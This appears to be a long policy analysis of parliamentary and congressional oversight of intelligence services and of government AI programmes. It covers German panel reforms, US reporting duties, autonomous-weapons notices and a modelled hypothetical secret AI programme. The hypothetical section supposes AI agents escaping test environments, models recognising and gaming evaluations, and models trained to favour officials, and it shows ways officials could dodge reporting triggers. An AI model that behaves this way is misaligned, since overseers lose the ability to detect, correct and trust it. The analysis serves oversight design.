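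In an interview with Aden and Dingeldey, in *Wie steht es um die parlamentarische Kontrolle von Nachrichtendiensten?*, von Notz called oversight "considerably better" than at the time of Snowden's leaks. He credited more staff, many formal investigations, and weekly meetings that last several hours, and did not mention the list of events. He was judging a panel that he led, but his explanation fits the experience of the American atomic energy committee, whose staff could check officials' reports for themselves.

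However, the public can see more of the investigations than of the notices. The panel sometimes publishes an assessment, and its activity report in the papers of the Bundestag elected in 2025 has a separate section on the commissioner's investigations. Notices under section 4 remain secret, so the panel may have learned facts through the list that the public has never heard.

The commissioner acts only on the panel's instructions, must announce visits beforehand, and faces the same refusals under section 6. The bill's drafters considered an independent intelligence commissioner but thought that creating one would give away parliament's own responsibility and probably conflict with the constitution. They also feared that an independent commissioner's public statements could play down problems and weaken the rights of the panel's minority.

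The reform also let intelligence employees write to the panel without going through their superiors, and barred the services from punishing them for doing so. This protected channel may matter as much as the list, because BND employees had spotted the improper NSA selectors ten years before the panel heard about them. However, the panel sends each complaint to the government for comment and may disclose the employee's name if that is necessary to establish the facts, which might deter some employees from writing.

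### What the panel has learned since

In a bill, the FDP-Fraktion (2020), the parliamentary group of the liberal Free Democrats, then in opposition, argued that the panel still depended on tips from the services or the media after the reform. It pointed out that committees of inquiry had uncovered the most serious problems only afterwards. Its examples were the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, the NSA's spying in Germany, and the services' part in the case of Anis Amri, who attacked a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016. The first two came before the reform and the third within weeks of it, so they are weak evidence of how well the new rules work. Members must also keep the panel's meetings secret, which makes it hard for them to say in public that they first learned something from a newspaper.

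In a recent case, the panel responded to events more than it discovered them. In October 2026 it expressed grave concern about a federal investigation of the former BND president August Hanning and his former office manager for suspected attempted treason and other offences. The panel's *Öffentliche Bewertung des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums* (2026) records that the government had reported to it fully and that it had ordered the commissioner to investigate. Prosecutors had already begun their own investigation by then. But the panel had not needed a notice about a particular person to recognise the general risk. In May 2023 it had warned that former officials were taking private jobs related to their intelligence work without any vetting, and that foreign regimes might benefit from their knowledge.

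The Federal Constitutional Court has forced larger changes than the list did. On 19 May 2020 it found the BND's powers to monitor foreigners abroad incompatible with the constitution's protection of private communications and press freedom, as the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des BND-Gesetzes* (2021) explains. In a later written question to the government, published by the Bundestag, members argued that the government had unlawfully withheld much of this field from the oversight bodies. The court required independent legal supervision that a foreign partner's claim to secrecy could not block. Parliament responded in 2021 by creating the Independent Control Council, which checks the BND's technical surveillance. Unlike the committee of inquiry in 2016, the council is therefore protected against partners' objections.

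In October 2024 the court found another BND surveillance power partly unconstitutional and gave parliament until the end of 2026 to fix it (Mihr, Jung and Härting 2026, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*). The Bundestag passed a much broader intelligence reform on 13 November 2026. Nina Warken, the minister who runs the Chancellery, told the Bundestag that the reform would move oversight to the Independent Control Council and also strengthen parliament's oversight (Hausding 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). Clara Bünger of the Left Party said it would make oversight worse. The German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) criticised the draft for expanding the services' powers while reducing controls (*Nachrichtendienste mehr Befugnisse weniger Kontrolle*).

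Warken's promise about the panel was still unfulfilled when the Bundestag voted. The coalition had discussed strengthening the panel but had produced no specific draft, according to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo BND und Verfassungsschutz künftig hineinschauen dürfen* (2026). The 2016 reform had also required the heads of the services to answer the panel's questions in public once a year. At the tenth hearing, on 5 October 2026, they asked for more powers, while fundamental rights received little attention, according to Leisegang's *Operieren in der Grauzone* (2026).

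The new powers make the list's gaps more important. The reform provides for the BND to take active measures, such as shutting down servers that foreign state hackers use. If it shut down the wrong server and nobody outside noticed, the mistake would not clearly fall under any of the three kinds of event. Unless another provision required a report, officials would have to decide themselves whether it was an "event of particular importance".

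## What Congress must be told about the US government's own AI

No single American law requires officials to keep Congress informed about the government's own AI. Congress wrote the main standing duties to cover nuclear energy and intelligence, decades before either field used much AI, so a committee's right to hear about an AI programme depends largely on which department runs it. Since December 2023 Congress has also required several notices and reports on AI, mostly from the Defense Department, and bills pending in December 2026 would require more. Most of these duties concern policies and plans, and few would require anyone to report that a system had failed or behaved unexpectedly.

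### How the host department changes the duty

On paper, the Energy Department has the broadest duty to inform Congress. Section 2259 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, the surviving atomic energy duty, requires the energy secretary to keep the responsible committees "fully and currently informed with respect to the activities of the Secretary". The wording doesn't limit those activities to nuclear matters. Read literally, it would cover an AI model that the department trained at one of its national laboratories, from the day the work began.

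The rest of the section supports that reading. The next subsection covers the Defense and State Departments, but only for "national security considerations of nuclear technology". The one after it lets committees demand information from any agency, but only in "the field of nuclear energy". Congress put no such limit on the energy secretary's duty, and courts usually treat a difference like that within one section as deliberate.

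The section's history suggests a narrower duty. *Public Law 95-110* (U.S. Congress, 1977) added the section to the Atomic Energy Act. The law's title describes an act to abolish the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and "reassign certain functions and authorities thereof", and the chapter containing the section has a similar heading. The joint committee had no authority over oil, solar power or general computing, so a law that only reassigned its functions would not have created a duty to inform Congress about them.

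The timing fits either reading. The House amended the bill on 5 August 1977, the day after President Carter signed the law creating the Energy Department, and the Senate then accepted the changes. Members therefore knew that the new secretary would also run programmes on fossil fuels and conservation, but they may simply have wanted to name the official who was taking over the nuclear work.

The broad reading is probably right, because a title rarely overrides clear words. Hibbs invoked the same duty over the Saudi technology licences, but those were nuclear, so the episode doesn't show which reading is correct. If the department's lawyers preferred the narrow reading, a committee could do little about it except use its budget and confirmation powers. Even the narrow reading would cover a model that the department built to design or maintain warheads, so the dispute matters for general-purpose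 models, which are also the most capable.

An intelligence agency that built the same model would fall under the National Security Act's standing duty to keep Congress informed of all intelligence activities. A model that helps analysts write reports or choose surveillance targets is plainly part of an intelligence activity. It is less clear whether a model still in training counts. Officials could argue that there was nothing to report until somebody had committed to using the model, as they argued about the CIA programme that Panetta cancelled.

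The Defense Department has the weakest general duty. Its part of section 2259 covers only nuclear technology, and it appears to have no standing duty over its work as a whole. Narrower rules fill some of the gap. The NSA and several other intelligence agencies belong to the department and owe the intelligence committees the same duty as the CIA. The department must also notify the defence committees 30 days before it starts a new special access program. If the military used AI agents to attack a foreign network, the 48-hour cyber rules might apply. But an ordinary classified project to train a model, with no special access restrictions and no operation yet, could fall outside all of these rules.

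| Who runs the programme | Standing duty | Does it reach a general-purpose AI model? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | All the secretary's "activities" | Yes on the wording, though the history leaves room for dispute |
| CIA, NSA or another intelligence agency | All intelligence activities | Yes, once the work counts as an intelligence activity |
| The rest of the Defense Department | Nuclear technology only | No |
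| Commerce Department | Neither of these duties | No |

A president who wanted to tell Congress less could therefore choose a host with weaker reporting duties. Funding can complicate this choice, because an AI project at a national laboratory that worked for an intelligence agency might have to be reported to both the energy and the intelligence committees. Some intelligence money does go to the laboratories, as shown by the House Intelligence Committee's proposal to withhold it unless they deny entry to people from countries such as China and Russia.

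### Notices about autonomous weapons

Congress has tied its most specific AI reporting duties to Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. These weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials normally review a weapon before formal development and again before the military uses it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need".

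*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes three reporting duties that Congress added in successive annual defence authorisation acts. All three require reports to the defence committees.

| Act for fiscal year | What the department must provide | When | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A briefing on any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days of the change | Event trigger |
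| 2025 | A report on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver | Every year until the end of 2029 | Periodic report |
| 2026 | A written notice of any waiver | Within 30 days of the waiver | Event trigger |

An official who wants to avoid the reviews can waive them or rewrite the policy, but must notify Congress either way. Both steps also leave a dated document, so a missing notice would be easy to prove. The waiver notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and it must describe the weapon, explain the waiver and estimate how long it will last. Congress required less detail in the 48-hour notices of sensitive military and cyber operations.

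However, thirty days is a long time for an urgent waiver, because the military could use the weapon in combat for most of a month before the committees heard about it. The notice gives only an expected duration, and nobody has to report again if the waiver runs longer. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring an update, since a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the annual report either.

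Somebody also has to decide that the directive covers a weapon. If the responsible staff conclude that it doesn't, they don't need a waiver and don't have to give notice. The 2023 version of the directive excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it would not cover an AI agent that broke into foreign computers, however little human judgement the operation involved.

The larger weakness is that the department writes the directive itself. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered the department to update it within 90 days, by early September. The 2024 act entitles the committees to a briefing on whatever changed. But if a new version dropped some of the reviews, officials would no longer need to waive them, and the committees could get that one briefing instead of a series of waiver notices.

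The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would reduce this risk by putting the review process into statute. It would also require that operators be able to intervene and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, as Liang reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). According to Basumallik and colleagues, the bill does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether waivers would survive. The House Armed Services Committee drafted a shorter section that would require the department to update its own policy and leave it more discretion.

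The Senate bill would also create a repository of incidents involving these weapons and military AI. It would record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which the people running a programme would rather not report. The repository would be an internal record, not a notice to Congress, but a committee that knew about it could ask for its contents. Staff who had logged a failure would also find it harder to claim later that nobody had noticed it.

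### Advanced models at the Pentagon

The act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, goes beyond weapons. It created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (usually AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work). The committee must set out a policy for evaluating and governing such systems, forecast how the technology will develop, and assess what adversaries are doing. It must report to Congress on this work by 31 January 2027.

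Officials could write all of that without disclosing any failed tests. The report is mainly about the future, and it is due only once, although the steering committee continues until the end of 2027. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget and required it to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before reporting. The law required the committee to be established by 1 April 2026 but did not require anyone to confirm that it had been. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it had been established. In March, Senator Jim Banks had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days, much as members of the old joint committee had to press for what the law already promised them.

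A separate section created a team to assess the AI models the department uses. The team must finish a standard assessment method by June 2027 and apply it to "major" systems by January 2028. The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each important milestone, starting with the creation of the team. These briefings are useful because they arrive regularly while the work is under way, but the team can meet a milestone on time with a method that finds little.

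The definition of a major system uses the wrong threshold. A system counts only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems used solely for research, development or testing are excluded. An email assistant for a headquarters would qualify, but a far more capable model that forty specialists used to plan cyberattacks would not, nor would a new model still under test. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the excluded systems arguably include the department's most advanced work, where the stakes are highest and monitoring is hardest.

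The department may still assess those systems voluntarily, but its leaders have given staff some reason not to rush those assessments. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the department that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning a model that does not fully do what its operators intend. A programme manager who took this seriously could in good faith regard a model's odd behaviour as a normal result of moving quickly, and see no reason to report it to a committee.

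The same act sets two other, narrower duties. A task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated computer environments where staff can experiment safely, had to brief the defence committees by 1 August 2026. The department also had to update them by 16 June on new security rules for AI contractors, meant to address dangers such as insider threats and sabotage of training data.

### New uses of AI by intelligence agencies

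Section 705 of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027, would create the broadest AI reporting duty for the intelligence agencies. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to report on any "novel use of artificial intelligence technology" that an agency is considering for the following year. The first report would be due 90 days after the bill became law, with further reports every 180 days until the section expired in October 2032. The reports would therefore be periodic, although they would cover a defined kind of event.

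A use counts as novel in any of these cases:

- The capability has not previously appeared in the agency's inventory of AI uses.
- The use would break a restriction in that inventory.
- The use is "high-impact" as executive branch policy defines the term.

The executive branch controls each of these tests. Agencies write their own inventories, so a broad entry such as "analysing text with language models" might also cover a much more powerful model used for a much more delicate job. The White House can widen or narrow the meaning of "high-impact" by changing its policy. The second test is also odd because it requires an agency to report that it is considering breaking its own rule. If officers broke the rule without planning to and a supervisor found out afterwards, the section would not require a report, since nobody had been "considering" a breach.

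The interval between reports creates a similar gap. Suppose an agency thinks of a new use for AI a month after one report, adds it to the inventory and starts it two months later. By the time the next report is due, the use is in the inventory and under way, so officials could argue that it is neither novel nor under consideration. This could happen often without bad faith, because companies now release new frontier models many times a year. Requiring notice before the first use would close the gap, but agencies would have to send many more notices.

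Training a model would probably not require a report either, because the section covers capabilities that an agency is considering "employing", and an agency can train a model for a long time before anyone plans to use it. Once use was less than a year away, however, the report would have to reveal much of the earlier work, including the hardware, the expected cost increases and the tests. The section is not limited to spying or operations abroad, so an agency would also have to report plans for internal uses, such as letting AI agents write its software or manage its networks, unless the inventory already included them.

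Despite these gaps, members would hear about a use under section 705 while they could still object to it. Agencies would have to state the risks they had identified, the tests they had yet to carry out, and whether they had the money for those tests. A busy official giving a general briefing might easily leave out an unwelcome fact, such as that the agency wants to use a system it cannot afford to test. The reports would also go to the full intelligence committees, and section 705 has no "due regard" clause of its own to justify telling only their leaders.

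Other parts of the bill deal more directly with mistakes. Section 702 would have the director review how agencies use AI to help choose targets for lethal attacks, and report to the committees within 180 days. The report would have to list the tools, how much autonomy they have, and whether a person must check their output before it leaves the agency. The director would also have to commission an analysis of how frontier models could introduce errors into targeting, but the bill does not list that analysis among the report's required contents. The section requires only one report, so the committees would learn only about the tools in use that year.

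Section 703 would require a process for tracking incidents in which someone or something compromises an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The paragraph it would add does not require anyone to send the results to Congress. Officials would still decide, as they do now, whether a serious incident was a significant failure that they had to report under the standing duty. The bill gives the job of keeping the records to the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer, but Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reported that it was unclear whether anyone held that post.

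### Following the money

The House Intelligence Committee's own bill for the year would instead prohibit the agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees. According to the bill's text, as reported by Federal News Network, a "significant" amount of intelligence funding does not appear in the budget documents that agencies send to Congress, and the agencies report too little on its finances during the year. The bill would require a "full, complete, and accurate cost" for each programme, project and activity in the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget.

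A duty to disclose costs would catch some things that section 705 would miss. Training a frontier model is expensive, so the spending should show up long before anyone decides how to use the model. The duty would also apply to any project that cost money, whether or not an official considered it novel, significant or operational.

But cost is a poor guide to how a model behaves. A committee could know exactly what a training run cost and not know that the model had tried to deceive its testers. The rule would also not cover work that another department paid for, or models that a company lent to the government for free. And some agencies may not know their own costs well enough to comply. They have had to produce audited annual accounts since 2014, yet only one has ever received a clean audit. The bill would require better accounting systems, which would take time to build.

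The two proposals therefore address different kinds of concealment, and Congress could enact both. The House bill would also "significantly" increase funding for agencies' use of frontier models, but its public text gives no amount, so outsiders cannot tell how much activity either duty would have to cover.

### Where the 2027 bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals appeared to have become law by early December. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill had been on the Senate calendar since 20 May, and the House Intelligence Committee had approved its version on 20 July. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, after attaching an unrelated measure on voter eligibility. An attempt to begin debate on the Senate's version failed on 14 July, with 50 of the 60 votes it needed. LegiScan's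 *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows another motion to take it up on 27 July.

The House and Senate still had not agreed on a text for the defence bill in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists only House documents. Such delays are common, and the previous year's act did not become law until December. But bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to start again. The delay may also hold up the intelligence proposals, because Congress sometimes passes the intelligence bill as part of the defence bill, as it did for fiscal year 2025.

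### Early access to companies' models

The government can also obtain advanced AI without building it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

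Officials with early access to a model may learn that it is dangerous several weeks before anyone else outside the company does. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about how its AI testing framework worked.

The administration's refusal to publish does not show whether it also kept the information from Congress, because it could have briefed members in secret. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. There are decent reasons for some secrecy, since test results might reveal a company's trade secrets or show attackers how to misuse a model, but those reasons apply much less to a closed briefing.

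Congress's right to such a briefing again depends on which agency does the work. If the NSA tested a model for its usefulness in cyberattacks, the intelligence committees could invoke the National Security Act's duty to keep them informed. S. 4615 would expand testing of companies' models, with the companies' consent, at the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. If Commerce Department staff ran the same tests, neither that duty nor section 2259 would apply, and the committees would have to request or subpoena the results.

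Three proposals to regulate frontier AI would give the Commerce Department a larger role. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator there, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. As of 4 December none was law:

| Proposal | Status or sponsor | How the government would learn about or control models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards |
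| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

These measures would give the executive branch information from companies, but a separate duty would be needed for that information to reach Congress. The need would be greatest under the SAFE AI Act, because evaluators working inside a company could see failures that it had never published. Congress could easily draft a requirement to notify a committee whenever the regulator blocked a model, or decided not to block one that its evaluators considered dangerous. Congress would learn more from the second kind of notice, since a company whose model had been blocked would probably complain in public anyway. Unless the definition of a developer included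 government agencies, a model that an agency trained for itself could fall outside the regulator's authority altogether.

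## Both designs applied to a hypothetical secret AI programme

To compare the two designs on the same facts, suppose that a US agency secretly trains its own general-purpose AI models, producing a new one every few months. The programme has a director, about 900 cleared staff and a small safety office that tests each model and advises the director but cannot stop a model from being used. Copies of the current model work as agents, carrying out long computer tasks on their own, and help to build the next model.

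Two committees oversee the programme. Every notice goes to all their members in writing, with no exception that lets officials tell only the leaders. Real laws seldom require this much disclosure, but because these terms are the same under both designs, any difference in the results comes from the design.

Under the standing duty, the director must keep the committees fully and currently informed about the programme's activities. The wording follows the duty that the U.S. Congress imposed on the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946.

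### Five sample triggers

A drafter who had read about the risks of advanced AI might write the other design like this:

| Trigger | Text |
|---|---|
| Research | If AI systems lead more than half of the programme's research and development in any calendar month, the director must notify the committees within 14 days after the month ends. |
| Escape | If an AI agent gains access to a computer, account or network that it has no authorisation to use, the director must notify the committees within 48 hours after any employee or contractor learns of it. |
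| Theft | If any employee or contractor finds evidence that an unauthorised person may have obtained a model's weights, the director must notify the committees within 48 hours. |
| Testing | The programme must complete the agreed tests of each model within 30 days after 50 of its staff first have access to it. The director must notify the committees within 7 days after a score passes an agreed limit, or after the programme misses a test deadline. |
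| Lending | The director must notify the committees at least 15 days before another agency uses a model, or before the programme runs one on another agency's behalf, and must state the purpose. |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model.)

The research trigger borrows from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which the AI company Anthropic proposed publishing how much AI research is done by AI. The testing deadline runs from the staff's first access because a secret government model would never have a public launch. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that even with companies, someone who watches only launches will miss models already in use inside the laboratory.

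Some of the wording is meant to prevent evasion. Without the phrase "on another agency's behalf", the programme could avoid reporting by running another agency's searches itself and handing over the results, because the other agency would not have used the model. The word "may" in the theft trigger stops officials from delaying a report until they are certain, which could take months.

### Ten unwelcome facts

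The table shows how likely each fact is to reach the committees under each design. These ratings are judgements based on who would have to report the fact and what they would lose by reporting it, and others could reasonably disagree with several of them. The standing duty covers all ten facts, so its column shows only how likely compliance is.

| Unwelcome fact | Standing duty alone | Triggers alone | Both | Nearest past case |
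|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI now does most of the programme's research | Likely | Likely (research) | Likely | The harbour mining, a change in a programme that Congress already knew about |
| A model has a dangerous ability that no test was looking for | Likely | Not covered | Likely | The fallout finding that a commissioner held from December 1958 |
| An agent leaves its test environment | Doubtful | Likely (escape) | Likely | The clashes with Iran after the April 2026 ceasefire |
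| The model recognises tests, so the results mean less | Doubtful | Not covered | Doubtful | The 1956 safety letter on the Fermi reactor |
| Someone may have stolen the weights | Likely | Likely (theft) | Likely | The weak controls on American warheads in Europe |
| Another agency borrows the model for surveillance inside the United States | Doubtful | Likely (lending) | Likely | The NSA's eavesdropping after 2001 |
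| The director overrules the safety staff | Unlikely | Not covered | Unlikely | The 2004 renewal of that eavesdropping without the Justice Department's certificate |
| Managers postpone a test that might pass a limit | Unlikely | Likely (testing) | Likely | Presidents' avoidance of the word "hostilities" |
| Engineers train the model to favour particular officials | Unlikely | Not covered | Unlikely | Reagan's order not to report the Iran finding |
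| Managers move money from another budget | Doubtful | Not covered | Doubtful | The Iran arms money that went to the contras |

The standing duty works best where officials can present a fact as an achievement. A director would be glad to tell members that research had sped up, or that a model had unexpectedly learned to find flaws in widely used software. The director would be less likely to add that people no longer check most of the research, or that nobody knows what else the model can do. The research trigger would at least give members a number. Members would also be likely to hear about a possible theft, because investigators from another agency would know about it and the director could not count on their silence.

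An escape is easy to play down under a standing duty. Engineers build test environments partly to find their weak points, so a manager could honestly record an escape as a useful result. The escape trigger would require a notice anyway, but it might also require one every time an agent used the wrong shared folder. After fifty trivial notices, members might not read an important one.

No trigger covers a model that recognises tests, and this gap also weakens the testing trigger. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, its scores stay below the limit and the director owes no notice. The standing duty covers any strong doubts the safety staff have about those scores. But the director could call those doubts an open research question and wait for the staff to agree, which they might never do.

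A drafter could add a trigger requiring notice whenever the director rejected the safety staff's written advice. This would probably work for a while, but the director could then avoid the trigger by asking for advice in conversation or by sending drafts back until the staff wrote something acceptable.

Training a model to favour particular officials may be the most dangerous item in the table, and neither design handles it well. The people who must inform the legislature could be the ones who benefit. A reporting trigger would also be hard to word, because the programme has to train its model to follow instructions from authorised people. Officials could describe a model that protected the director from investigation as one that respected the chain of command.

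The missing money is different because a trigger with a dollar threshold would be simple to write. The drafter of these five triggers focused on how AI behaves and overlooked accounting. Anyone who knew all ten facts in advance could cover more of them, so the count of five covered facts is not evidence of how well real lists would do.

### Coverage against compliance

A little algebra shows when each design wins. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real rates.

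Let q be the triggers' coverage, the share of unwelcome facts that fall within their words. Let c be compliance with the triggers and d compliance with the standing duty, which covers everything. The share of unwelcome facts that reach the committees is then:

- qc with triggers alone
- d with the standing duty alone
- qc + (1 − q)d with both, since officials report listed facts at the rate c and the rest at the rate d

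Officials report more unwelcome facts under triggers alone than under the standing duty alone when q, the share of those facts that the triggers cover, is greater than d/c. Suppose that officials report 90 percent of listed facts (c = 0.9) and 30 percent of the facts that only a standing duty covers (d = 0.3). Triggers alone then lead to more reporting if they cover more than a third of unwelcome facts. At q = 0.5, as in the table of ten facts, officials report 45 percent of unwelcome facts under triggers alone, 30 percent under the standing duty alone and 60 percent under both together.

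The formula for both duties together assumes that an official who ignores a trigger will also ignore the standing duty. If the two decisions were independent, the standing duty would sometimes lead an official to report a listed fact despite having ignored the trigger, and the result would rise slightly, to about 0.62.

The advantage of triggers depends on d, which in turn depends on how strong the committees are. In 1946 the U.S. Congress backed the standing duty by letting the joint committee subpoena witnesses and documents. If such powers raised d to 0.6, triggers would do better only if they covered more than two thirds of unwelcome facts. A weak committee that got only a tenth of these facts from a standing duty would do better with almost any list of triggers.

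A value of 0.9 for c may be too high, because some of the reports on military force were prompt but contained little information. If c is 0.6, triggers would need to cover half of unwelcome facts to match the standing duty.

Coverage will also shrink as AI changes. New models fail in new ways, and every model may eventually exceed a test limit that once singled out the dangerous ones, so the notices would no longer distinguish between models. Even today's measures are weak. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found existing evidence, including benchmark tests, insufficient for tracking or forecasting how far AI is automating AI research. Officials can also reduce coverage. If they gave a new model to only 49 people, for example, the period for testing it would never begin.

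The next table shows what happens as q falls. The last column covers the case where officials treat the list as complete, so d drops to 0.1 for anything not on it.

| Coverage of triggers (q) | Triggers alone | Standing duty alone | Both | Both, if officials treat the list as complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
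| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

If coverage started at 0.5 and halved every year, triggers alone would fall behind the standing duty after about seven months. Congress usually passes at most one defence authorisation act and one intelligence authorisation act a year, so it could not update the list that quickly by statute. The committees could revise it by agreement with the director, as the Senate committee did with Casey, though an agreement binds officials less firmly than a statute.

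Officials can reasonably treat a list as complete, because courts often presume that lawmakers who name some things mean to leave out others. A busy director may also just use the list as a checklist. In the last column, adding a list to a standing duty leaves the committees worse off when q is below a quarter, but adding a standing duty to a list never reduces the total in this model. A congressional committee that already has a working standing duty therefore takes some risk when it adds a list that soon goes out of date.

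A list could also have the opposite effect, because it gives officials examples of what members consider serious, and a conscientious director might apply the same standard to events it omits. If that raised d to 0.4, both designs together would bring out 0.65 at q = 0.5. Putting the word "including" before the list, or adding a sentence saying that other matters remain reportable, makes this more likely but cannot guarantee it.

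The arithmetic also gives every fact equal weight. Triggers are easiest to write for things that can be dated or measured, but some of the worst facts, such as a model's hidden loyalty to particular officials, can't be. If those facts are given more weight, the effective coverage of the five triggers is below one half.

### What silence tells a committee

The designs also differ in what members can infer when the committees hear nothing, which is most of the time. Economists have studied this as a problem of voluntary disclosure, in which someone can withhold a fact but cannot lie about it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under some conditions, others can infer the withheld fact from the silence.

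Suppose a safety test scores a model from 1 (alarming) to 5 (reassuring), each score is equally likely, and the director may keep the score private. If members assumed the average, 3, whenever they heard nothing, a director with a 4 or a 5 would report it. Silence would then mean a score between 1 and 3, or 2 on average, so a director with a 3 would report it too. A director with a 2 would follow for the same reason. Only a score of 1 would stay hidden, so members could treat silence as the worst result.

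This reasoning depends on members knowing that a score exists. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it can fail when they are unsure. Suppose there is an even chance that the programme has not run the test. A director with a 1 or a 2 can then stay silent, because members cannot tell that director from one who has no score. If members hear nothing, their best estimate of the score is about 2.6, which is higher than the director's true score.

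The testing trigger moves the committees from Dye's case towards Grossman and Milgrom's. Once its deadline passes, members know that either a score exists or the director owes them a notice. A standing duty cannot give them the same assurance about an event that nobody foresaw. For example, members who have never considered that a model might favour particular officials will not notice that they have heard nothing about it.

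The theory also assumes that disclosure has no drawbacks, that officials care what the committees think, and that members are suspicious of silence. All three assumptions are less likely to hold for secret work. Officials may fear a leak more than a senator's suspicion, and a committee that wants the programme to succeed may take silence as good news.

Silence should reassure members less when officials comply less often with the duty to report. Suppose a listed event has a 20 percent chance of happening in a given year, so that it happens in 200 out of 1,000 years. If officials report it 90 percent of the time, they keep quiet in 20 of those 200 years. The committees then hear nothing in 820 years, including the 800 without the event, and the chance that it happened in a silent year is about 2 percent. If officials report it only 30 percent of the time, they keep quiet in 140 of the 200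 years, and the chance rises to 140 in 940, or about 15 percent.

A committee that relies on a standing duty alone therefore learns little from a year without reports. If there were ten possible independent events like this, the chance that at least one had happened would start at 89 percent. Silence about all ten would lower it only to about 80 percent under the standing duty, but to about 22 percent if triggers covered every one. If no trigger covers an event and no standing duty supplements the list, the chance that the event happened remains 20 percent after silence.

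Members could easily misread a good list for this reason. After two years without a notice, they would be right to feel fairly confident that there had been no escapes or thefts, but they might feel just as confident about matters the list doesn't cover.

Congress can make the absence of a report more informative by requiring the director to sign a statement every quarter that no listed event has occurred. A director who wanted to hide an event would then have to lie in writing, which is riskier than leaving something out. This works much better with a list than with a general duty to keep Congress informed, because a director can nearly always defend the claim "I have told you everything important."

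### A threshold met on expectation

In the calculation, a trigger plainly happens or doesn't. But even a measured trigger can still require much judgement, as a recent example from Anthropic shows. The company's safety policy contains a threshold for progress that AI has sharply accelerated. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, to meet it, the company must "observe or expect" models to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and it must be plausible that AI, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the gain.

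On 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended the filing for its planned share offering to state that it had met this threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the safety assessment of its newest released model that the model itself did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

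There is good reason to count expectations, because benchmark scores improve only after the research that produced the models is over, and a company that waited for them would act late. Early notice also matters a great deal to a committee. But Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration the company expects, or when, so outsiders cannot check the forecast. An official who didn't want to report could avoid it by forecasting less acceleration.

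The observed figures also left much room for judgement. From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave internal data to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Most of the METR team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them. In their main analysis, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, but different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Whether the company had passed a threshold of twice the earlier rate depended partly on the choice of method for fitting the curve.

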